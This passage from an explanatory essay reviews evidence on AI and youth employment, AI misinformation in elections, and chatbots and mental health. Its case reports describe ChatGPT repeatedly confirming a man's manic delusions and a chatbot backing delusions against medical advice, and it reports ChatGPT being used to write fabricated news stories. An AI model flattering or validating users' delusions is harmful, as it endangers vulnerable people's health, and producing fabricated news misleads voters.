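They also point out in the August revision that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The same ageing effect weakens this argument. Suppose employers cut their recruitment of 22-year-olds by a fifth in 2022 and keep it at the lower level. After one year, only the youngest quarter of the 22-to-25 group is smaller, so the whole group has shrunk by 5 percent. It has shrunk by 10 percent after two years and 20 percent after four. A single fall in hiring in spring 2022 could therefore have kept the gap growing until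 about spring 2026, provided that hiring stayed low. After that the gap should stop growing, so much further widening in 2027 would count against this explanation.

### Over-hiring, remote work and education

The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, where cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic could have hurt young programmers even without AI. They add that by November 2022, employment of exposed young workers relative to their less exposed peers was about the same as before the pandemic, so the later decline is more than the end of a hiring boom.

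The 2025 version of the paper controls for this kind of problem more broadly, by comparing exposed young workers with less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts all its hiring by 10 percent because interest rates have risen, the cut affects both groups and so doesn't affect the comparison. The control fails if the bank cuts only its trainee analysts because there are fewer deals to analyse. It can also remove a real effect of AI, for instance when a call centre installs a chatbot and then shrinks every department.

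Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026) reports on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study which found that remote work has made businesses more reluctant to hire inexperienced people. The study identifies this as the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, finds that junior workers' share of hiring fell in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work can explain the fall.

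Yet in the payroll data, the gap remains after controlling for remote work. Researchers may disagree on this because the jobs people can do from home are mostly done on a computer, and those are also the jobs AI can do. If 90 out of 100 occupations were either both remote and exposed to AI or neither, researchers could only use the other 10 to separate the two explanations.

Controlling for education makes more difference and shrinks the gap. If something other than AI has hurt the job market for graduates, the smaller gap is the better estimate. But if AI itself has hurt that market, the control removes part of the damage being measured. The 2025 paper found the pattern both in occupations with many graduates and in those with few, which suggests that education doesn't fully explain it.

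Some of the divergence also began before people widely used generative AI. Whatever caused it may have continued afterwards, and its results would now look like an effect of AI.

The best evidence that AI played a role is the type of work affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the system. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second. The researchers argue that interest rates, education and remote work do not naturally predict both this difference and a decline concentrated among the young. Still, tasks that are easy to hand over to a machine may also be the ones employers drop first in any slowdown.

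### How the estimate moved

Successive versions of the study gave a bigger number each time:

| Version | Data up to | Shortfall | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most against least exposed fifth, within firms |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most against least exposed fifth, within firms |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, without the firm control |

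The last figure uses a different comparison from the first two, so the apparent increase of half in a year is overstated. On the 2026 measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in the data up to July 2025 to 19 percent.

After the researchers improved their data processing, the estimates that control for changes within firms still pointed in the same direction but depended more on exactly how the model was specified. The researchers say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

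The apparent starting date of the decline has also moved. In the raw figures, exposed young workers begin to fall behind around the release of ChatGPT. With the firm control, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. This partly agrees with the Google economists' position on 2022 and 2023. The later date also makes the AI explanation more plausible for the later years, because companies had had time to adopt the tools by then.

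The ADP sample also doesn't represent the whole country. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Part of that difference comes from recent Census Bureau changes to how one of the surveys weights its respondents.

### What other data show

Studies of the whole American labour market mostly find little effect on jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in an analysis dated 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. A year earlier, the lab had examined how the mix of occupations changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Its researchers described the labour market as broadly stable in an article for Brookings.

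In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to follow graduates aged 22 to 25, the group people worry about most, through summer 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching did not change the result.

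Their finding and the Census Bureau's 5-point fall in employment could both be right. If the most exposed subjects account for a fifth of all graduates and the others are unaffected, a 5-point fall among that fifth lowers overall graduate employment by only 1 point, which is easy to miss in a household survey. In addition, a graduate who ends up in a badly paid job still counts as employed.

Studies that divide workers by occupation tend to find larger effects. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving their jobs any faster. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that the rate at which unemployed people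 find work fell most among exposed workers with stable employment histories. But less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023, so the paper calls AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor".

Even the St. Louis Fed's own articles give quite different explanations for the decline in young workers' employment. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) blames a labor market with little hiring or firing, which hurts young people because they depend on new vacancies. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* ties 45 percent of the fall in their employment rate, and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate, to what it calls AI job demand.

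All these studies infer the effect of AI from what an occupation involves. Humlum and Vestergaard instead looked at which employers had adopted it in Denmark, where they could link workers and workplaces in unusual detail. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the 2025 version of their study found effects on earnings and hours that were precisely estimated and close to zero. The 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reproduces the decline among young workers in exposed jobs. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI.

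This is strong evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm adopts a chatbot and stops hiring juniors, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Staff may use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages them to, in which case the two groups of firms have similar exposure to AI. A firm that does not use AI may also lose orders to one that does, and hire fewer people as a result.

Using American résumés and job advertisements, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to do without juniors may be the most likely to adopt it. Denmark also has different labour laws and a different business cycle from the United States, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

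### Why the total can hide the loss

A study could find no effect on total employment even if AI had cost young workers jobs, because they are a small part of the workforce. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of jobs in November 2022. The two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for 66 percent of jobs across all ages. If the same share applies to young workers, those in the most exposed occupations held about 4.9 percent of all jobs.

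If AI caused the entire 19 percent gap, the loss would equal about 1 percent of all jobs. The difference between 110 and 89 is 21 percent of the group's original size, and the group held 4.9 percent of all jobs. Spread over more than three and a half years, the loss is less than 0.3 percent a year. Over a similar period, employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the sample's most exposed occupations and by 2.0 percent in its least exposed, so a loss of this size could easily go unnoticed among ordinary changes in employment. If firms hired an older worker for every young one they turned away, total employment would not fall.

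The labour market can improve overall while getting worse for beginners. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs found the mismatch between workers and available jobs had fallen below its pre-pandemic level, and partly credited AI. That would help most workers, but not a graduate whose first job had disappeared. The loss to young workers also does not show that AI has reduced employment overall.

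### What employers and workers say

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts by the reason the employer gives, including AI. But an employer may name AI because investors would rather hear that it is automating than that it hired too many people or that sales are down. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting until December 2025. He has investments to protect, but anyone can check an announcement against what the software could do at the time.

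Companies have reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs when talking to shareholders, which makes those claims poor evidence, but they have reason to hide it in official notices. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. A company that says yes invites bad publicity and gains nothing, so an unticked box is poor evidence that AI played no part. Managers may also not know whether AI contributed. Suppose AI made a team of ten slightly faster, and the firm then dismissed two of them because orders fell. The second dismissal might not have happened without both the faster work and the fall in orders.

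Workers usually know even less about the reason. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (Gaines, 2026) contrasts recent graduates' views with economists' doubts. A graduate who hears nothing back from an application has read that AI is replacing people like her, but she rarely learns whether the employer chose someone else, froze the post to save money or gave the work to a chatbot.

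In an August 2026 YouGov survey by Jeffrey Dixon, about 3 percent of respondents said that they had lost a job to AI. Because that share is so small, a few mistaken answers can distort it. If 1 percent had really lost a job to AI and 2 percent of everyone else wrongly believed they had, the survey would also show about 3 percent, and two-thirds of those answers would be wrong. The survey can also undercount losses when a firm blames "restructuring" for a dismissal that AI made possible.

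A larger problem is that questions about lost jobs miss most of the harm that the payroll studies describe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, like Kaymak, find that the change comes mainly through reduced hiring, with no matching rise in people leaving their jobs. Layoff notices don't record an employer's decision not to recruit. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment benefit records, which generally leave out people who have never had a job.

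Suppose a firm would have advertised ten trainee posts but, because of AI, advertises six. Two hundred people apply and 194 are turned down. With ten posts, 190 would have been turned down, so four of the applicants missed out on a job because of AI. Nobody can say which four, because the firm never ranked candidates for the posts it didn't advertise. If all 194 blame AI for their rejection, 190 of them are wrong. The firm can truthfully say that it has not replaced any workers with AI, even though AI led it to hire four fewer people.

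## Has AI-generated misinformation changed elections or beliefs?

Researchers have not shown that AI-generated misinformation changed the result of a national election, but their usual methods could easily miss an effect large enough to decide a close one. AI-generated fakes have reached voters, and conversations with chatbots change people's political opinions in experiments. But ballots are secret, so researchers can't look up how a person who saw a fake video voted, and they can't observe how that person would have voted without seeing it.

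### From the fake to the result

A fake can change an election only if voters see it, it changes what some of them think, and enough of those people then vote differently or stay at home to change who wins.

There is plenty of evidence that people make such content. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The group found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it. Spending on them had reached $137 million by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 on AI-made ads in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million. Foreign governments' operatives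 also use AI tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories and tried to place them in small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven imaginary reporters.

Not all of this is misinformation, since some campaigns use AI only to replace stock footage of, say, a handshake.

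Finding out how many people saw a given fake is harder. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received a robocall in 2024 in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. For most fakes, only the platforms know the number, and on encrypted messaging apps even a rough estimate is difficult. Surveys are a poor substitute. Motyl and Gurley's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites one in which 47 percent of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content. That figure includes people who mistook a real photograph for a fake and leaves out anyone who saw only fakes good enough to fool them.

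For most famous fakes, there is no further evidence. Experiments can show whether similar material changes opinions, but very few track participants' voting, and commentators often infer the effect on votes from who won.

### Why a null result proves little

Suppose 5 percent of voters see a fake and it changes the vote of 1 in 100 of them. The candidate who benefits gains 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the vote, or 0.05 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points from sampling alone, 60 times as large, so a poll of that size would not detect the gain.

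In an electorate of 6 million, though, 300,000 people would see the fake and 3,000 would change their vote. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 6,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million.

The probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is called its statistical power. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups in which about half the people support each candidate, and they use the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between the groups, they need roughly

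$$n \approx \frac{3.9}{\delta^2}$$

people in each. If the groups are two otherwise identical electorates, and the fake circulates in only one of them, $\delta$ is 0.0005 and each group needs about 16 million people. An experimenter who shows the fake to everyone in one group is looking for a full percentage point, which takes only 39,000 people per group.

Many experiments are much smaller than that. With 2,000 people in each group, a fake that changed 1 vote in 100 would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in ten. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so an estimate of zero would be good evidence against a 10-point effect but almost no evidence against a 1-point effect.

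Small studies can also lead to false blame. In the same experiment, an estimate would have to exceed about 3 points to count as significant, so any study that detected the 1-point effect would exaggerate it at least threefold. If newspapers report only the significant results, readers will think the fake is far more powerful than it is.

Studies of ordinary campaigning are often much larger. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites Kalla and Broockman's research, which covers 49 field experiments and estimates that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. It also cites an eight-month social media advertising campaign that reached 2 million persuadable voters and had small but detectable effects on turnout. These results make it unlikely that a single fake moves several percent of an electorate, which some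 warnings before 2024 seemed to imply, but they do not rule out a shift of 0.05 percentage points.

### Slovakia's fake recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both denied it was real. Slovakia's pre-election "silence period", when the media may not discuss the election, made a public rebuttal harder. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated flatly that the fake "swung" it.

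Part of the case for this was Šimečka's lead in the exit polls, but the gap between those polls and the count is mainly evidence that the polls were wrong. Exit polls interview people who have already voted, so if the clip had changed their votes, the polls should have shown that too. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) suggest in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters had been unwilling to talk to pollsters.

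Other proposed reasons for Fico's victory include years of pro-Kremlin campaigns, weariness with the war in Ukraine and a government that only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted. These make the clip look less important, but they don't rule out that it affected the result. More than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation, so the distrust that helped Fico probably also made the clip more convincing. As with the *Courier*, several causes could each have been necessary for the outcome.

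Fico's party finished about five points ahead of Šimečka's. The clip would have had to switch 2.5 percent of all votes directly from one party to the other to account for that lead. If one voter in five heard it, it would have had to switch one listener in eight, which is hard to believe given how few votes most campaigning changes. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico's majority depended on the Slovak National Party, which cleared the 5 percent threshold for seats by only about 0.6 points.

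Nobody knows how many people heard the clip. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, and other politicians shared it on the messaging app Telegram, where Harabin had more than 10,000 followers. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* claims that the clip played a key role but acknowledges that its analysis is speculative.

AI clearly produced the disputed material in only one of the two cases, Slovakia's. In *Slovak Election Targeted by Pro-Kremlin Deepfake Hoax*, the Central European investigative outlet VSquare describes the clip's sound as poor and unconvincing at first hearing, with subtitles to help. A skilled impersonator could perhaps have made something as good. If so, the harm could be large compared with a baseline of no clip at all, but close to zero compared with one in which the same people had no AI.

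### Romania's annulled vote

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, led the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23 percent of the vote. The president then declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had organised thousands of social media accounts to promote Georgescu. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the round, ruling that one candidate had improperly received preferential treatment (Newsday, 2024).

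According to VSquare, the declassified files describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became more active two weeks before the vote. Of the accounts involved, 797 dated from 2016 and had been largely inactive until 11 November. Real users also took part, coordinating on Telegram and Discord, and organisers allegedly paid influencers to spread the material. TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had tried to promote Georgescu and the party AUR in comments. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) gives that figure.

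Very little of this concerns generative AI. Fake accounts, paid influencers and organised supporters existed long before ChatGPT. TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses the videos each user sees, is an AI system, but it is a different deployment from a tool that makes fakes. Blaming "AI" for the episode combines two accusations, one against the recommendation system and one against generative AI, and the evidence for the second is thin.

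Romania's general prosecutor said in September 2025 that Russia had run a large online operation with bots and trolls. But according to Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election*, neither the prosecutors' report nor the court's original ruling shows how the interference altered the vote. The annulment itself does not show that the interference changed the result, because a court can annul an election over one side's unfair advantage whether or not that advantage changed the outcome.

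Georgescu's supporters also can't use a ruling in his favour to settle whether the TikTok campaign won him votes. In March 2026, an appeal court excluded much of the evidence against him as unlawfully obtained, according to Brussels Signal's *Romanian court says evidence against Georgescu ‘obtained unlawfully’* (2026). But VSquare notes that none of the charges against him concerned the campaign itself.

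The top two candidates were due to advance to a second round. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, so he would probably have qualified without the campaign unless it gained him hundreds of thousands of votes. But only about 2,700 votes out of more than nine million separated second place from third, so a shift of 0.05 points could have given him a different opponent.

### The 2026 midterms

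Republicans lost heavily in the American midterms. The headline of an article published afterwards gave a confident verdict: *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican campaigns and their allies had paid for most of the AI-made ads. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender, but Talarico won.

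Paxton's loss doesn't show whether the ad worked. He might have lost by more without it, or it might have offended people and lost him votes. Comparing races with and without AI ads wouldn't settle this either, because campaigns spend most on races they expect to be close, and those races already differ from the others.

The estimated effect of AI here also depends on the baseline. Without AI, the campaigns would presumably have spent much of the $187 million on conventional ads, some of them also misleading, so the effect of AI could be tiny even if the ads worked. Researchers who met at Georgetown University just before the vote still considered basic questions about the technology's effectiveness open, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

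### What chatbots can do in experiments

Two large sets of experiments, published in December 2025, show that conversation with a chatbot can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

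The average effect was 9.4 points, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the same fraction of the average effect lasted, it would shrink from 9.4 points to between 3 and 4.

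The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), covered the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Across the experiments, the effects were much larger than those usually found for political advertising, and about a third remained after more than a month.

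A shift of 3.9 points on a rating scale does not mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 out of 100 in favour of Harris will still vote for Trump. People near the middle are the most likely to switch, and an average does not show how many of them there were.

Exposure is an even bigger obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, whose conversations lasted an average of nine minutes and seven turns. They doubt that people outside a survey would sit through such demanding discussions. If 1 percent of voters had a conversation like this during a campaign and 1 in 25 of them changed their vote, the result would move by 0.04 percentage points. Rival campaigns could also use persuasive chatbots and cancel some of each other's effects.

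The experiments could also understate the danger for other reasons. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and voters who don't know this may be less guarded. The models have also improved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. It cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

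AI can also persuade people without misinforming them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models were most persuasive when their arguments contained many factual claims, and the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. But telling one model to use fabricated information produced more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. A chatbot that changed votes with accurate arguments would have affected the election, though many people would not call that a harm.

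### Meta's 2020 experiments

To get evidence from a real campaign, researchers have had to work with the platforms, because only the platforms can change what people see in their feeds. The most ambitious attempt took place on Meta's Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. It predates ChatGPT and concerned ads and recommendation algorithms, but any similar test of AI-generated content would face the same difficulties.

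In one experiment, which Simon and Altay cite, researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the vote. They found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. In another, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Many readers concluded that the algorithm did little political damage and even protected people from misinformation.

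Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the control group was a flawed baseline for part of the study, because Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election. The changes were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and they reduced the amount of misinformation in the control group's feeds.

Suppose the normal algorithm shows 30 untrustworthy posts in every 1,000, the emergency version 20 and the newest-first feed 25. In an experiment run while the emergency version is in use, switching users to the newest-first feed will raise their exposure from 20 to 25, which makes the algorithm look protective. Switching them from the normal algorithm would have lowered their exposure from 30 to 25.

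The criticism applies most directly to the finding about exposure to misinformation. It also means that the control group had a milder feed than usual for part of the time, which would have made any harmful effect of the normal algorithm on attitudes harder to detect, though it does not show that there was one. Even a perfect comparison would have missed any effects that reached people with the newest-first feed indirectly, through their friends, newspapers and politicians.

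### Exaggerated fears and slow damage

Simon and Altay argue that the fears about 2024 were exaggerated. Most people's votes depend on party loyalty, identity and economic circumstances, and it is hard to get the attention of the rest. American campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in that election cycle, so a few more misleading messages had to compete with many others. Simon and Altay think politicians' willingness to lie matters much more. Tech Policy Press similarly reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

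This is the more convincing view of election results so far, but it rests largely on elections in which campaigns made little use of the technology. The absence of a visible effect when spending on AI-made ads is below $50,000 is weak evidence about a year in which spending is $187 million.

The other reply is that the worst damage may be slow, as voters who know that any video could be fake stop believing true ones. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude, "I'm not going to believe anything". The Atlantic Council (2024) recounts a viral claim from 2024 that photographs of a crowd greeting Harris were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there. De Nadal and Jančárik mention the "liar's dividend", the benefit a dishonest politician gets when people are so sceptical that he can dismiss true evidence as false.

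The designs described above would mostly miss this. Suppose the share of people who believe a genuine news video falls from 80 to 70 percent over five years. During a six-week experiment, it would fall by only about 0.2 points, and by the same amount in both groups, because people in the control group also know that fakes exist. A study that counts only the fakes people believe would even record an improvement if a voter went from believing 80 of 100 true clips and 5 of 10 fakes to believing 60 and 3.

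Slow damage is hard to detect, so people can easily allege it without proof. Slovaks' trust in their media was already at a historic low before the fake recording appeared, and AI cannot have caused that earlier decline. Simon and Altay add that alarming talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. If so, warnings about fakes cause some of the damage, and the companies that make image generators are not to blame for all of it. But people who wanted to dismiss the Harris photographs would have had a weaker excuse if AI could not produce convincing crowds, so the tools may well have contributed to the damage.

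## Have chatbots worsened their users' mental health?

Chatbots have probably worsened the mental health of some vulnerable people, but nobody knows how many, or whether users as a whole are better or worse off. Companies can keep a record of what each person typed and what the chatbot replied, which is a kind of evidence researchers lack for elections. But that record can't show how the same person would have fared without the chatbot.

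### What to expect if chatbots have no effect

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, of the users active in a given week, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would overstate the total.

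The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two figures into 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gives no new percentages. At the old rates, 900 million users would include 630,000 people in the first group and 1.35 million in the second.

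These numbers are rough because the conversations are so rare. If 5 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's software catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 3 others, it would report 7 in 10,000, or 0.07 percent. Nearly half of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

Even perfect figures would not show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its 900 million weekly users died at that rate, 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If one in ten of those people had told ChatGPT about their distress, there would be 8,100 deaths a year with a chat log that mentions it. Some of the logs would contain bad replies, because a chatbot with that many users will sometimes answer badly. A journalist could therefore find a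 new case every day even if ChatGPT had caused none of the deaths.

But this calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 5 percent, there would be 85,050 deaths instead of 81,000. Nobody counts suicides among ChatGPT users, so an increase or decrease of 4,050 deaths would go unnoticed.

### Distressed people seek out chatbots

Comparing users with non-users can mislead, because people who feel bad may use chatbots more as a result. This reverse causation can produce a large difference between the groups even when a chatbot harms no one. For example, if 200 people in a population of 1,000 are depressed, and 40 percent of the depressed and 20 percent of the others use a harmless chatbot every day, then 80 of the 240 daily users (33 percent) are depressed, compared with 120 of the other 760 people (16 percent). The relative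 risk is above 2, the level that some courts look for.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32.0 percent had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9 percent of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had about 30 percent higher odds of such symptoms. The researchers call their results "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use more AI.

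Some details of the survey fit a causal effect better than others. Personal use was associated with worse symptoms, but use for work or school was not. That could mean that confiding in a chatbot is harmful, or that unhappy people are more likely to confide in one. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, while those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher. If AI caused the symptoms, one would expect the heaviest users to have the worst symptoms, though the difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error. The association was clearest among people aged 25 to 64 and was not significant among the youngest respondents, aged 18 to 24.

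Following the same people over time helps a little. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) studied more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. They surveyed them four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots were lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Loneliness could be driving people to chatbots while chatbots also make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

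*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, finds that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being, because these users spend less time with other people. In the first survey, users picked one main purpose for using the chatbots, but in the second they rated several purposes separately, so some apparent changes in use may come from the change in questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who look to AI companions for emotional support. But a bereavement or a divorce can shrink someone's network, lower their well-being and lead them to start using a chatbot, all in the same month, and surveys taken months apart cannot show the order of those events.

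### The cases people hear about

News stories and lawsuits are a poor sample of what happens to users. Editors have no reason to run a story about someone who felt much the same after talking to ChatGPT. Lawyers sensibly choose clients whose chat logs look bad, so nearly every log made public through lawsuits will look bad.

More lawsuits do not necessarily mean more independent evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings such cases, filed three in San Francisco in October. Each complaint could be well founded, but together they cannot show how common the problem is.

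People helped by a chatbot are much harder to find, because a crisis that never happened leaves no hospital record. There may be many of them. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous. That is about 5.4 million people, and 92.7 percent of them called the advice somewhat or very helpful. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 adults under 50, 35.2 percent said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support, and 5.5 percent regularly spent hours doing so.

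These ratings are weak evidence of benefit. Someone in a manic episode may rate a chatbot as very helpful when it agrees that he is a genius. A teenager who felt better after talking to a chatbot might have felt better by the next morning anyway, or might have talked to a friend instead.

### Case reports and hospital records

The most detailed evidence of serious harm comes from psychiatrists' accounts of single patients. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that his ability to predict the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians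 and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

According to the report, doctors found no drug use or current physical disorder, which excludes some other explanations but not all. A first episode of mania often comes in a person's twenties, sometimes without warning, and mania makes people talk more and sleep less. Some of the heavy chatbot use may therefore have been an early symptom. Given how consistently ChatGPT agreed with him, it still seems likely to have made the episode longer or more severe.

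In other cases, the order of events suggests that the chatbot was not the original cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. The chatbot cannot have caused the onset of his psychosis, though it may have hindered his recovery. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The paper treats the chatbot as one of several factors, not the primary cause.

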